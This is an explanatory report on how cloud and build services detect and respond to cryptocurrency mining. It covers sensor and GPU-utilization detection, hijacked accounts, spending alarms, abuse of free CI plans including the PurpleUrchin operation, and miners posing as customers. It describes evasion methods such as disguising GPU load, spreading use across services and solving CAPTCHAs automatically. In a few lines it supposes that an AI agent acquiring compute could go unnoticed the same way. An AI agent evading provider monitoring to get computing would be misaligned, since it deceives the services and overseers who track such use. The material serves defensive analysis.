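*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough study of GPU mining, placed a magnetic sensor costing about $3 against the outside of a computer to pick up the magnetic field from the GPU's power cables. A GPU computes hashes in large batches, and the current rises and falls with each batch. On one NVIDIA card, mining with Ethereum's old algorithm produced a clear peak in the signal at about 1,500 cycles a second. The card computed 32 million hashes a second, which implies batches of roughly 21,000 hashes.

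Deep-learning training, 3D graphics, video processing and a physics simulation did not produce this peak. Xiao and colleagues then altered the mining program to find what caused the peak. It disappeared when they removed either the hash computation or the memory lookups between hashing steps. They concluded that other repetitive programs were unlikely to look like mining, because only mining was limited by memory speed in this way. That conclusion seems too strong today, because memory speed often limits language models too when they generate text. Anyone who deployed the sensor now would need to test it on these models.

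With one second of measurement, the system detected over 98% of mining on average across 14 GPU models, with a false-positive rate below 0.7%. It did about as well on five mining programs it had not been trained on. In a room with more than 30 servers, it detected 97.4% of mining and raised no false alarms. Scrambling a program's file, which can defeat hash matching, made almost no difference because the GPU still had to perform the same calculation.

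Some disguises worked better. Running two mining algorithms at once reduced detection to 70.6%, and running a demanding game or graphics test alongside the miner could push it below 50%. Pausing was less effective. The system still caught at least 81% of miners that were idle for up to about three quarters of the time, and idling that much lost them about three quarters of their income. A detector trained on one GPU model caught an average of 83.3% of mining on the other 13, but only 49% on the one where it did worst.

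Providers would have to install sensors to use this method, because a GPU's built-in power meter is too slow. Xiao and colleagues report that it typically takes about 100 readings a second, but measuring a signal that repeats 1,500 times a second requires more than 3,000. The sensor must be within about 24 centimetres of a metal-cased machine. Xiao and colleagues suggest that one sensor could cover all the GPUs in a server, but they tested only computers with a single GPU.

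### High, steady GPU use

GPU utilization is much easier to collect. On NVIDIA's chips, it is the percentage of time that the GPU was running at least one task. A reading of 100% means the GPU was never idle, though parts of it may have been unused.

Tanana measured GPU utilization for three set-ups of XMRig on a consumer graphics card. The miners kept the GPU about 92% busy on average, but a game and a 3D design program also used it heavily, so a high average could not distinguish them from mining. Steadiness was more useful. The standard deviation of utilization, which measures how far readings typically stray from their average, was less than 3.1 percentage points for the miners and at least 4.7 for the game and the design program. The miners also filled at least 96% of the GPU's memory and kept it full.

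Tanana turned these observations into a simple set of rules and tested them on ten more XMRig configurations and five legitimate programs. The rules caught eight of the miners but missed two because their load varied between 60% and 90%. They also wrongly flagged one legitimate program, PassMark, which measures a computer's speed by putting it under heavy load. FurMark, a similar program from the earlier measurements, had the same high, steady utilization as the miners, and only its memory use distinguished it from them.

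Tanana tested so few programs that the error rates are very rough. Detecting eight out of ten miners is compatible with a true detection rate of about 44% to 97%, and wrongly flagging one out of five other programs is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1% to 72%. As a rough illustration, if a provider had 10,000 GPU machines and ten of them were mining, it would flag eight miners and about 2,000 innocent customers at Tanana's rates. At the rates Xiao and colleagues reported, one reading from each machine would flag nearly all ten miners and about 70 innocent customers.

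Tanana's legitimate programs included no AI work, although many cloud GPUs do it all day. AI work can also be heavy and continuous. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) used non-stop matrix multiplication at 100% intensity as its training workload in an experiment on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU. Memory use may not help to tell training from mining either, because some AI software, including the TensorFlow library by default, reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts and keeps it. A long training run could therefore satisfy all of Tanana's rules even though it involves no mining.

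The L40S experiment also ran a program that stood in for a miner. While it ran, the GPU's clock speed stayed fixed, but the reported utilization did not match it. The paper treats this mismatch as characteristic of miners, which it says work the GPU without showing up in the utilization figure. That is doubtful, because the program was not a real miner and Tanana's real miners showed utilization of about 92%. A provider that relied on such a mismatch could easily miss XMRig.

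A computer with low processor readings may still be mining. Some miners stop when the user opens Windows' Task Manager, which displays the computer's load, and others pause whenever someone is using the machine. A provider that measures from outside the machine doesn't trigger the first behavior, but it would still record long idle periods if a miner worked only at night. An office's overnight rendering jobs could produce the same pattern.

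## Bills, quotas and new machines on stolen accounts

A miner who breaks into one server gets only that server's processors, while someone who steals the login to a whole cloud account can order new machines until the quota runs out. Peacock cites a September 2022 Google report in which 65% of compromised cloud accounts had been used for mining.

The provider's activity log records each order with the user's name, the time, the type of machine and the data centre's region. Reading this log doesn't require scanning a machine's memory or watching its traffic, so encryption and private relays can't hide anything in it.

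Microsoft and AWS have published detailed accounts of such attacks. Microsoft's 2023 account describes cases from about a year of investigations on Azure, its cloud service. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* covers a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and targeted both EC2 and ECS, Amazon's service for running containers.

### From the login to the first machines

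The intruders in the Amazon campaign had working credentials with nearly the permissions of an administrator. GuardDuty flagged them because they logged in from an unfamiliar network and location, then issued commands that were unusual for those accounts. Microsoft also found that attackers often signed in through proxy services or from unusual locations, and that one group used the same version of a Python program for everything it did.

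Nearly all the accounts in Microsoft's cases lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft saw no signs of password guessing and suspected leaked credentials. Some later attackers did guess passwords, including those described in The Hacker News' *Storm-1977 Hits Education Clouds with AzureChecker, Deploys 200+ Crypto Mining Containers* (2025).

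Microsoft calculates a risk score for each login, and the attackers' logins it investigated scored high. The customer decides how to respond to a high score, for example by making the user prove their identity again. Some attackers made their location less conspicuous by working from Azure machines in other customers' accounts. Microsoft therefore advises customers to treat a successful login from an Azure address they don't own as a strong warning.

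The intruders in the Amazon campaign next checked what the stolen account could do by looking up its quotas and sending several machine orders marked as "dry runs". For a dry run, AWS reports whether the order would have succeeded, without starting a machine or charging for one. The commands appear in the customer's activity log, but a customer who hasn't set an alert would have to look for them. AWS suggests that customers who don't normally use dry runs set an alert for them.

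An intruder who wants more machines than the quota allows has to request an increase, which is risky because Microsoft reviews the requests and some require a support ticket. Attackers still obtained increases, in some cases up to a month before they used them. Quota increases are among the first things Microsoft's investigators look for, especially when several come close together or in regions the customer doesn't use. Intruders without permission to raise the quota used up the available quota in one region after another, and some left behind a burst of failed orders.

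Attackers can get around the review. *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2024) describes an operation called AMBERSQUID that spread its mining over several less familiar Amazon services, so it never triggered the approval that a large order of ordinary virtual machines would have needed. The operation could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day.

The Amazon intruders worked within existing quotas and had miners running within 10 minutes of getting in. They created dozens of ECS clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack. On EC2, they set up 14 groups of machines that AWS would enlarge automatically. They requested 20 machines for each group at first and allowed each to grow to 999, for a total of 280 machines initially and nearly 14,000 at most. When they reached the limit on automatic growth, they ordered more machines directly to use up the remaining quota. They also turned on a setting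 that prevents accidental deletion, so victims had to turn it off on each machine before deleting that machine.

Microsoft does not report the time from login to mining, but in the case it describes most fully, the attacker spent three hours ordering GPU machines in region after region. The users who placed the orders had never created a machine before, the customer had never used GPUs, and the regions were unusual for that customer. Microsoft attributes the hurry to the attacker's need to make a profit. The owner might notice at any moment, so a thief who orders one machine a week risks losing the account before earning much from it, a risk that someone renting on their own account does not face.

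Attackers in Microsoft's cases often targeted GPU machines, even after Ethereum gave up proof of work. Microsoft measured the chips on a surviving offshoot of Ethereum, where NVIDIA's A100 computed 175 million hashes a second, about seven times as many as the cheaper T4. The offshoot's smaller rewards mattered less to people who weren't paying for the chips. The Amazon intruders also requested GPU machines, although the one mining script AWS published ran on ordinary processor cores.

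The customer and the provider each know something the other doesn't. A company knows whether one of its engineers planned to rent 20 GPU machines in another region. AWS saw similar commands in many customers' accounts, and its engineers identified the campaign from that pattern. On Azure, an intruder can move a victim's subscription, which holds the machines and the charges, into an organization the intruder controls. Some later records then go to the new organization, where the victim's security team can't read them.

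Miners who break in through a software flaw leave far fewer of these signs, because they can use machines the customer is already running. Such break-ins have become more common. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 44.5% of the break-ins observed on Google Cloud in the second half of 2025 to software flaws, up from 2.9% in the first half. The share attributed to weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%.

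### What triggered the alerts, and what the attacks cost

GuardDuty detected the Amazon campaign through unfamiliar logins and commands, and through connections to the domains of a known mining pool. A newer feature then combined these signals into a single alert of critical severity. Detection therefore did not rely on account records alone, and AWS does not report how many victims it would have found without the pool's domains.

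AWS says it alerted customers quickly, but doesn't report the delay or the losses. The delay can't be worked out from the published dates, because AWS gives 2 November as the start of the campaign and The Hacker News (2025) gives the same day for its first detection. Microsoft reported that organizations had incurred more than $300,000 in computing fees, but its wording doesn't make clear whether this was one victim's bill or several combined.

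A victim can receive an alert and still lose a lot of money. In autumn 2024, Microsoft told the US Agency for International Development that someone had guessed the password of an administrator's account in a test environment. The intruder had used that account to create a second one and mined cryptocurrency with both. According to FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking*, the agency's charges came to about $500,000. The agency began continuously monitoring its cloud security alerts only afterwards.

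Other victims have no monitoring. Microsoft has described large campaigns against student and pay-as-you-go accounts on Azure, which often had weak passwords and no active security service. The owners of these accounts may not notice the mining until they see their bill.

### How a spending alarm works

A spending alarm compares what a customer has spent with a forecast based on earlier spending, and sends a message if the difference is large enough. The large providers all offer one, but the details differ in ways that matter to a victim.

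Azure's alarm forecasts each day's total from the previous 60 days, accounting for regular patterns such as a peak every Monday. It flags a total outside an expected range around the forecast. Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* explains that the check runs 36 hours after the day ends, so that all the charges have arrived.

Amazon's alarm runs about three times a day. AWS warns that its billing data can be up to 24 hours old, so detection can take that long too. Since November 2025, the alarm has compared spending in the latest 24 hours with spending in the same hours on previous days (AWS, 2025). Before that, it compared an unfinished day with complete days, which delayed detection because half a day of heavy spending could look like a normal full day.

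Customers can also set a threshold so that small cost deviations don't trigger alerts. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* gives a deviation of $200 and 20% as an example. Google's standard alerts arrive the next day.

Suppose a company has spent about $200 a day for two months. The alarm's forecast is $200, with an expected range of $150 to $250, and the company has set it to send a message when spending is at least $100 above the forecast. At noon, an intruder starts enough machines to raise the bill to $9,000 a day. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* gives a price of $32.77 an hour for a large GPU machine, so about eleven of them would be enough.

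The extra cost is $8,800 a day, or about $367 an hour. After one hour, the total for the past 24 hours is already about $567, well outside the expected range, but the alarm doesn't have the data yet. With a 24-hour delay, as Amazon's could have, the company would lose $8,800 before being alerted. On Azure, 12 hours would remain in the day and the check would run 36 hours after the day ended, when the company would have lost $17,600.

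Suppose another customer opens an account and spends $400 a day from the first day. Amazon's alarm can't assess this spending at first, because AWS requires at least 10 days of history. After that, its forecast matches the $400 the customer spends each day, so it never sends an alert. In a year, the customer would spend $146,000, about as much as the intruder would add to the first company's bill in 17 days. The customer wouldn't want an alert, because the alarm is meant to warn of unexpected charges.

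A small test on a real account shows the same behaviour. Kodaka (2026), in *What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at*, recorded an unexpected charge of $4 to $5 a day starting on 9 March. Amazon's alarm marked it as unusual within the first week but sent no message, because Kodaka had set a $20 threshold for the total. The first message came on 16 March, when the total had reached $28.99. Kodaka deleted the resource that day, but the messages continued until 20 March. Kodaka concluded that the alarm would eventually have classified the charge as normal if it had continued.

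Slow growth can also go undetected. If a customer starts at $400 a day and spends 1% more each day, the daily bill doubles in about 70 days without rising by more than $8 from one day to the next. Kodaka lists gradual increases among the changes that Amazon's alarm has trouble detecting.

The 10-day requirement also helps thieves who run a service that the customer has never used. If the alarm monitors each service separately, it has no history for that service and can't flag unusual spending on it for the first 10 days. At Brucato's figure of $10,000 a day, an operation like AMBERSQUID could run up $100,000 in charges in that time. Customers can have the alarm monitor the whole account instead, which should avoid the problem if the account is old enough.

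Providers have recently built faster alarms for AI services that charge by use. Google Cloud's early alerts for the Gemini API and Vertex AI should arrive 20 to 40 minutes after the usage. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, announced spending caps that cut off an AI service within minutes of reaching a limit. Nambi's list of services does not include ordinary virtual machines. In August, AWS (2026) extended its own alarm to other companies' models on Bedrock, such as Anthropic's Claude. Someone who rents GPU machines and runs a model on them would still come under the slower alarms.

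### Minutes for the attacker, hours for the bill

The quickest defence on record looks for leaked access keys rather than for mining. Programmers sometimes publish these keys by accident on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Amazon searches GitHub for its customers' keys and, within two minutes of a key appearing, restricts what that key can do, according to The Hacker News' *EleKtra-Leak Cryptojacking Attacks* (2023). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, leaked keys there on purpose and found that one group was using them within five minutes. Unit 42 had to remove Amazon's restriction by hand to see what the thieves would do next. The group had nonetheless been active for at least two years, probably because it found other keys that Amazon had missed.

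Defenders have little time to react once a thief has a working key. In the Amazon campaign, mining began within 10 minutes. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who gained full control of an Amazon account in eight minutes in November 2025. No spending alarm for virtual machines works that fast, though Google's half-hourly memory scans come much closer.

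At $367 an hour, an alert after 30 minutes would limit the first company's loss to about $180 if someone acted on it immediately. If nobody read the alert for two weeks, the loss would be about $123,000. Faster detection saves little for a customer who doesn't read alerts, unless the provider stops the machines itself. Providers are reluctant to do this, presumably because they could shut down a hospital's or a bank's legitimate work by mistake.

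### Who pays for the stolen time

The customer usually bears the loss by contract. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, authorized or not, except to the extent that Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. Many Azure customers buy through resellers, and Microsoft makes the resellers liable for fraudulent use and unpaid bills.

Microsoft may grant a reseller a single credit for up to the first 30 days of charges on a customer's hijacked account. The reseller must apply within 60 days of the first fraudulent use, regardless of when anyone discovers it. Since September 2024, the reseller must also have had multifactor authentication in place for its own administrators when the fraud began. This gives resellers a financial reason to adopt multifactor authentication, which Microsoft had found missing in nearly all its 2023 cases.

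Resellers can't rely on Microsoft to warn them of fraud. In *Azure compromised account*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Chris (2023) described an intruder who ran up more than $50,000 in charges on a customer's account in three days in November 2022. Chris had subscribed to Microsoft's fraud alerts but received none, and Microsoft refused a refund. This is one side of a dispute, and the incident predates the credit scheme, which covers fraud from April 2023 onwards. But Microsoft tells resellers that its alerts don't detect all fraud. It advises them to monitor spending in other ways and to help customers give up unused quota, which limits how much a thief can order.

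These rules weaken the provider's financial reason to detect mining on stolen accounts, because it can charge the customer for the thief's machines. The provider can still lose money, since some victims can't pay, others get refunds, and a customer with an unexpected $300,000 bill may move to a competitor. Still, much of the effort has gone into tools that warn customers and leave the response to them.

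Google's credits for undetected mining shift some of the loss back to the provider. They also cover late detection, since Google Cloud lets the customer claim the costs from the start of the attack until the first warning. This gives Google a reason to warn early, even on weak evidence. The first warning can be about a login through an anonymizing proxy or activity on a program's long-dormant account. The customer is still responsible for stopping the attack.

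The customer must have followed Google's list of security practices and must provide evidence of the attack, such as logs or unusual charges. Google can also ask for a copy of the mining program, which would help it recognize the program in later scans. The credits have no cash value and expire after 12 months.

The strictest condition is that customers must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, not of its discovery, so the programme suits fast, expensive attacks better than slow ones. If mining began on 1 March and the customer first noticed it on the invoice in early April, it would be too late to claim.

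## Mining on free build services and free hosting plans

Companies that gave computing away had more reason to stop mining than companies that sold it, because they had no hijacked customer to bill for freejacking. From 2020 to 2022, several of the companies offering free computing publicly described the abuse they had seen and the changes they were making.

### Why build services attract miners

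Programmers use continuous-integration (CI) services, such as GitHub Actions, to build and test software automatically. They keep their code and a file of commands in a repository, a project folder that records every change, on a site such as GitHub. Each time someone changes the code, the CI service starts a new virtual machine, runs the commands on it, reports whether the tests passed and deletes the machine.

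The commands can start any program. A CI service with a free plan will run a stranger's code within seconds and at its own expense, so a miner only has to name a mining program in the file. Heavy processor use doesn't stand out because, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robbery on DevOps*, ordinary building and testing also take a lot of computing.

LayerCI, a small CI company, described one such miner in 2021. A timer on GitHub Actions made 717 changes in a month, or about one an hour, to a repository called MyFirstRepository-Flask. The changes appeared to come from the repository's owner, and each one prompted four other CI services to start a machine and mine a coin called WebDollar. At the coin's peak price that April, the mining earned about $77 a month.

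That is little money for a month of computing on four services, but the miner paid nothing and the timer ran the jobs automatically. Rising prices also made the effort more worthwhile. LayerCI put the total value of all cryptocurrencies at $190 billion in January 2020 and $2 trillion in April 2021.

### Starting a job on someone else's project

Miners could also use GitHub Actions through projects that belonged to other people. Anyone can copy a public repository, edit the copy (known as a fork) and send the edits to the original project as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Many projects test each pull request automatically to save the maintainers time. Until April 2021, a complete stranger's pull request could start those tests, and the attack worked like this:

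1. The attacker forks a project that uses GitHub Actions.
2. In the fork, the attacker adds commands that download and run a mining program.
3. The attacker opens a pull request.
4. GitHub reads the attacker's commands, starts a virtual machine and runs them. The mining begins before any maintainer has looked at the request.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, spoke to a developer named Perdok whose projects had received malicious pull requests. Perdok had seen a single attack launch up to 100 miners, and had found an account that opened hundreds of these requests. The earliest report came from a French software engineer in November 2020.

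GitHub paid for the computing. In an early user discussion, *Crypto-mining attack in my github actions through pull request*, one participant compared the effect on the project's owner to spam. The effect could be worse than spam, because GitHub sometimes blocked the owner's account for mining that a stranger had started.

In April, GitHub (2021) began penalizing the account that held the fork and required a maintainer to approve a first-time contributor's pull request before any commands ran. The approval covers only the version the maintainer has seen, so an attacker can't get a harmless edit approved and then add a miner to the same request. However, someone who had already contributed a harmless edit would no longer need approval under this rule. In July, GitHub gave maintainers more control over when newcomers need approval.

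A maintainer can spot this attack easily, since correcting a spelling mistake doesn't require downloading a mining program. But the new rule dealt with a fairly small part of the problem. According to TechBeacon, Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said pull requests were not the main way miners took processor time. A miner can open a new account and run commands in a new repository without anyone's approval.

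### Full queues and thousands of accounts

Travis CI offered free builds to open-source projects and was among the first providers to restrict such builds. In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (November 2020), the company said miners and other abusers had been tying up its build queues and slowing the service for everyone, but it did not say how many accounts or hours were involved.

Mining was probably not the only cause of the delays. Geerling reports in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench* that a new owner bought Travis CI in January 2019 and laid off many of its engineers a month later. In October 2020 the company sharply reduced the capacity for open-source builds on its older site, which led to backlogs lasting days.

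SourceHut, a much smaller code-hosting service, had the same problem in spring 2021, when it had about 23,000 users. According to SourceHut's *builds.sr.ht migration*, miners used dozens of accounts to submit so many jobs that normal users waited in long queues.

Docker published the most useful numbers. It runs Docker Hub, a public library of container images, which are the files from which containers start. Its Autobuild service created these images automatically from programmers' code. Docker (2021) reported that build hours doubled in April 2021 and that it had deactivated about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of the month. If miners caused the whole increase, they were using as much machine time as all genuine users combined.

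GitLab, a large competitor of GitHub, reported a "massive uptick" in mining in May 2021. GitLab (2021) said the mining raised its costs, caused intermittent slowdowns and kept its staff working around the clock, but it gave no figures. When Heroku, which hosts web applications, announced the end of its free plans in 2022, it said its staff were spending an "extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse, but it did not mention mining.

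Most of these companies describe a shortage of machines. A free service has a limited number of them, and genuine users complain when miners occupy them.

### Catching miners one account at a time

All of these services tried to detect miners and close their accounts, but that wasn't enough. In the week after Docker deactivated about 10,000 accounts, about 2,200 more miners appeared. Miners could open new accounts for almost nothing, and Docker had to find each one.

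Miners also learned how the detection worked. DeVault (2021), SourceHut's founder, described a "cat & mouse game" in which SourceHut updated its systems to recognize miners, the miners found a way around them and filled the queue, and SourceHut updated the systems again. In *Cryptocurrency is an abject disaster*, DeVault (2021) wrote that companies had formed informal working groups to share what they knew, but that their engineers were still losing.

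DeVault listed three of the miners' methods. Some miners capped their processor use to mislead monitoring tools. Others put the mining program inside the build process of a real free-software project, so the job looked like a normal build. Still others used leaked passwords to take over real users' accounts, which had innocent histories. SourceHut kept its countermeasures secret.

LayerCI found a user who hid Monero mining inside a web browser. The user's commands opened Chrome, loaded a mining page and kept it open for close to an hour. LayerCI considered ordinary mining programs fairly easy to detect from their files, but this mining ran in Chrome, which programmers often use on CI services to test websites. Each copy of the mining job earned about $2.50 a month, and LayerCI estimated that 60 copies would match a full-time wage in Vietnam, where the user appeared to live.

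Li and colleagues looked for miners by searching GitHub repositories and CI service logs for pool and wallet addresses. They found 1,974 cases of mining on 11 major CI services, and together the miners earned more than $20,000 a month. One operation had lasted 33 months without the CI service stopping it, even though outside researchers could find it with a text search. The search could only find miners who left these addresses in public view, so the real total was probably higher.

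Because detection was so unreliable, Li and colleagues proposed slowing miners down instead. Their system, Cijitter, looks for the steady, very frequent memory access typical of mining and inserts delays into jobs that show it. Mining is time-sensitive, so the delays take away most of a miner's income. Ordinary jobs still finish, and 94.3% of those they tested took less than 10% longer. A customer mistaken for a miner therefore waits longer for a build, but doesn't lose their account as they would with a ban.

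### Asking for a card, or for money

The services also made free computing harder to get. Travis CI replaced free open-source builds with a single allotment of 10,000 credits, enough for about 1,000 minutes on a Linux machine, and considered requests for more case by case. It soon said it was confident that the changes had brought the abuse under control.

Less than a year after the new pricing, Travis CI announced further measures because miners were now using free-trial credits (*Preventing Crypto Mining Abuse of Free Trials*, 2021). From 20 October 2021, new trial users had to provide a payment card, on which Travis CI placed a temporary $1 hold. The company acknowledged that this would not stop all of the abuse.

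GitLab had introduced the same check in May. New free users needed a valid card to run jobs on GitLab's machines, though they could still run jobs on their own machines without one. GitLab had already fixed several gaps in its system, for example by stopping the scheduled jobs of blocked users, but it said those fixes had helped without being enough. In July it also limited the free minutes that new public projects could use.

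GitLab's *Add "Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse"*, an internal planning document from that September, reports that the card requirement had reduced mining, but that mining was rising again because some miners were using one card to validate many accounts. GitLab couldn't detect this because it kept no card details. The staff proposed storing each card's type, last four digits and time of validation, so that when they found a bad card they could identify every account linked to it.

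The last four digits of a card number have only 10,000 possible values. If 100,000 people had validated cards, about ten would share each ending by chance, so a match between two accounts would be weak evidence that they used the same card. An ending shared by 500 accounts would be hard to explain by chance. GitLab could therefore find large-scale miners, but it would miss someone with three accounts.

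Other companies stopped offering free computing. Microsoft withdrew free build time from open-source projects on its Azure Pipelines service in February 2021 and sent them to GitHub Actions, according to The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*. Docker ended free Autobuilds on 18 June. SourceHut began charging new users for builds on 1 May and gave existing users 30 days to start paying. DeVault expected the change to affect about half of the service's users. By mid-June, SourceHut required everyone to pay, although people who couldn't afford it could ask for free credits (SourceHut, 2021). Heroku planned to begin shutting down its free applications and databases on 28 November 2022, after which its cheapest application plan would cost $7 a month.

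A fee stops miners only if it is more than they can earn. An engineer at CodeShip, another CI service, told The Record that miners sometimes paid for its cheap accounts and then mined at full capacity. A flat monthly fee lets a customer use far more computing than the fee covers.

### PurpleUrchin

The best-documented group of free-plan miners, which Sysdig described in October 2022 and named PurpleUrchin, got past most of these barriers. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) explains that Sysdig's scanner had detected suspicious behaviour in a container image on Docker Hub. The account behind it had published more than 130 images, which contained much of the operation's tooling.

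The operation was almost entirely automatic:

1. One container opened new accounts. It connected through a randomly chosen VPN server, so that each account seemed to come from a different place, and controlled a real web browser with simulated mouse movements and keystrokes. The group's own mail server received the confirmation emails.
2. A script created a GitHub repository for each new account and added a file of commands with a random name.
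3. Another script went through the list of accounts and told each repository to start mining. A single run could launch more than 30 copies of the miner.
4. The miners connected to the group's own relay, which hid the pools and wallets.
5. A web page showed the group which miners were running and how much they had earned.

Websites try to prevent automatic sign-ups with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy only for people. Many CAPTCHAs have an audio version for blind users, and Sysdig found signs that the group had used speech-recognition software to solve it.

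The group mined little-known coins such as Tidecoin instead of Monero. Its mining program ran inside Node.js, a common tool for running JavaScript, and Morin suspected that this helped it avoid detectors that look for XMRig. The group used the GitHub repositories for only a day or two, which was long enough because a free account came with 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) a month.

Sysdig found about 2,000 accounts on Heroku and 900 on Buddy, a CI service. For GitHub, Morin originally wrote "more than 30" accounts and listed 42 usernames, though some reports give 300. Morin estimated that a free account cost GitHub $15 a month and the other companies $7 to $10. If every account had used its full allowance, the providers' combined cost would have been roughly $21,000 to $30,000 a month, nearly all of it at Heroku and Buddy.

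In TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*, Morin said the operation had grown unnoticed partly because it didn't harm anyone directly or take over anyone's account. An AI agent that paid for its computing would have the same advantage.

Three months later, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* showed that the operation was far larger. The researchers collected more than 250 gigabytes of the group's containers and access logs and traced its activity back to August 2019. They believed the group was based in South Africa. It had created more than 130,000 accounts on various services, including 100,723 on Heroku, about fifty times as many as Sysdig had found there.

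The two Heroku figures can both be accurate, because Unit 42 had more data and counted accounts created over a long period, many of which may have been closed by the time Sysdig looked. Neither figure shows how many accounts Heroku detected. Heroku had announced the end of its free plans before either report appeared, and it has not said whether this group influenced the decision.

The group kept going after Sysdig published its report. A month later, in November 2022, it was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. It can't have kept this up for long, because it had only about 30,000 accounts outside Heroku. At three a minute, it would have opened that many in a week.

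GitHub's CAPTCHA at the time asked users to pick the spiral galaxy from several pictures. The group's program inverted each picture's colours, calculated a simple statistic about its red tones and chose the picture with the lowest value. Unit 42 didn't measure how often this worked, but it seems to have worked well enough, given the number of new accounts.

The group also left bills unpaid on some accounts with services that charge after use. One of the largest debts Unit 42 found was $190, but it suspected that others were much larger. Unit 42 concluded that the group had registered with fake or stolen cards, used the computing and abandoned the accounts when the bill came, a tactic it calls "Play and Run". A $1 hold like those GitLab and Travis CI used shows that a card works at the time, but not that the user owns it or that a later charge will go through.

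Outside researchers had found earlier campaigns in much the same way. Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* describes how the security company scanned images on Docker Hub and found a mining campaign on four services within hours of its launch. Aqua told the services, which blocked the campaign, but it later returned. Aqua reported that the attackers then set up 92 Docker Hub registries and 92 repositories on Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, in four days. Outsiders could examine these groups' tools because they were kept in a public library. A group that used only private storage would have been much harder to find.

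### Which response reduced the mining

Nobody has published figures for mining on free services before and after these changes, so we can't calculate how much each response contributed. The order of events suggests that restricting access to free builds did more than detection and other technical fixes. Docker and SourceHut tried detection first, found that the miners kept coming back, and then ended free builds. GitLab's technical fixes helped, but it saw a clear improvement only after it required cards, and that improvement lasted less than four months.

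Ending a free plan was the most effective measure because it removed the miner's profit regardless of how well the miner hid. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) recalls that before SourceHut required payment, periods of working detection alternated with near-complete outages. DeVault describes the mining as a past problem and complains instead about AI companies' crawlers that download SourceHut's pages so aggressively that they cause dozens of brief outages a week.

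At the services that ended free computing, that change probably explains most of the decline in mining, while detection mainly kept the services running until then. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because coin prices fell steeply in 2022. Some of the mining must also have moved elsewhere, since PurpleUrchin used several services at once and kept looking for more. Closing one free plan would have made the others more attractive.

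The restrictions hurt genuine users too. Geerling, who had connected more than 200 open-source projects to Travis CI, found on the first day of the new pricing that no builds were running because the credits had already run out. The companies also had commercial reasons to ask for payment cards. In a separate proposal, GitLab staff wanted free users to provide a card so that they could buy extra build time with a single click.

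### GitHub Actions and free hosting in 2025 and 2026

GitHub still gives away a lot of computing. GitHub (2025) cut the price of its build machines by up to 39% from January 2026 and left the free monthly minutes unchanged. It also planned to charge for jobs that customers run on their own machines, but reconsidered after complaints. GitHub Actions remained free for public repositories, according to heise online's *GitHub stops subsidizing Actions in private repos*.

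GitHub therefore depends on detection more than the services that closed their free plans. It gives cryptocurrency mining as an example of forbidden bulk activity, according to a copy of its rules that ConductAtlas stored in June 2026. A commenter in the programmers' forum discussion *So, does GH actions just let me execute code for free* noticed that GitHub's build machines also block dozens of mining-related websites. That would stop a careless miner, but not one with a private relay. GitHub hasn't published how many miners it catches.

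GitHub also has much more activity to check. Use of Actions grew from 500 million minutes a week in 2023 to 2.1 billion in 2026, largely because of AI-generated code, according to figures from GitHub's chief operating officer quoted by CyberMaterial. The 2026 figure is equivalent to about 208,000 machines running day and night. A miner running a few hundred jobs would account for a tiny fraction of that.

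Mining on free plans continues on a smaller scale elsewhere. Netlify, a web-hosting company, described a campaign whose wallets had collected about $6,500 by December 2024. It estimated that the campaign cost the affected cloud companies $20,000 to $30,000 a month while it was active. GitLab still treats mining on its build machines as a category of abuse, and as of late 2025 its support staff could validate outside contributors' payment cards by hand, as GitLab's *Handling compute minutes and Storage* describes.

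Some users say that GitHub now punishes the wrong people. In June 2026, a maintainer reported in *GitHub Banned All CI for Our (OSS) Org* that GitHub had cut off builds for a whole open-source organization because of what outside contributors had done. If so, GitHub's 2021 decision to penalize the fork's account did not protect this project. The maintainer still sympathized with GitHub and blamed GitHub's difficulties on the large number of accounts run by AI agents.

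In a March 2026 post, *GitHub permanently banned my account for using Actions to validate VPN nodes*, another user described losing an account over jobs that tested free VPN servers. The jobs did no mining and, by the user's estimate, ran for about an hour a day in total. But they contacted large numbers of outside servers, and one job rotated through 15 access tokens, the codes programs use to log in. GitHub first suspended the account for "suspected compromise". Both posts give only the user's side, but if this one is accurate, GitHub was reacting to something other than the amount of computing.

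## Miners who looked like ordinary customers

Some miners opened new accounts instead of using free plans or hijacked accounts. They acted like growing businesses, explaining why they needed a lot of computing and asking for GPUs. They resembled an AI agent that pays for its computing more closely than other miners did, but most of them never meant to pay.

### Charles Parks's training company

Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, mined cryptocurrency on two large cloud providers from January to August 2021. He used more than $3.5 million of computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Prosecutors did not name the providers. DCD, a data centre news site, reported that the indictment placed one in Seattle and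 the other in Redmond, which suggests they were Amazon and Microsoft. The Seattle company lost $2.5 million and the Redmond company more than $969,000.

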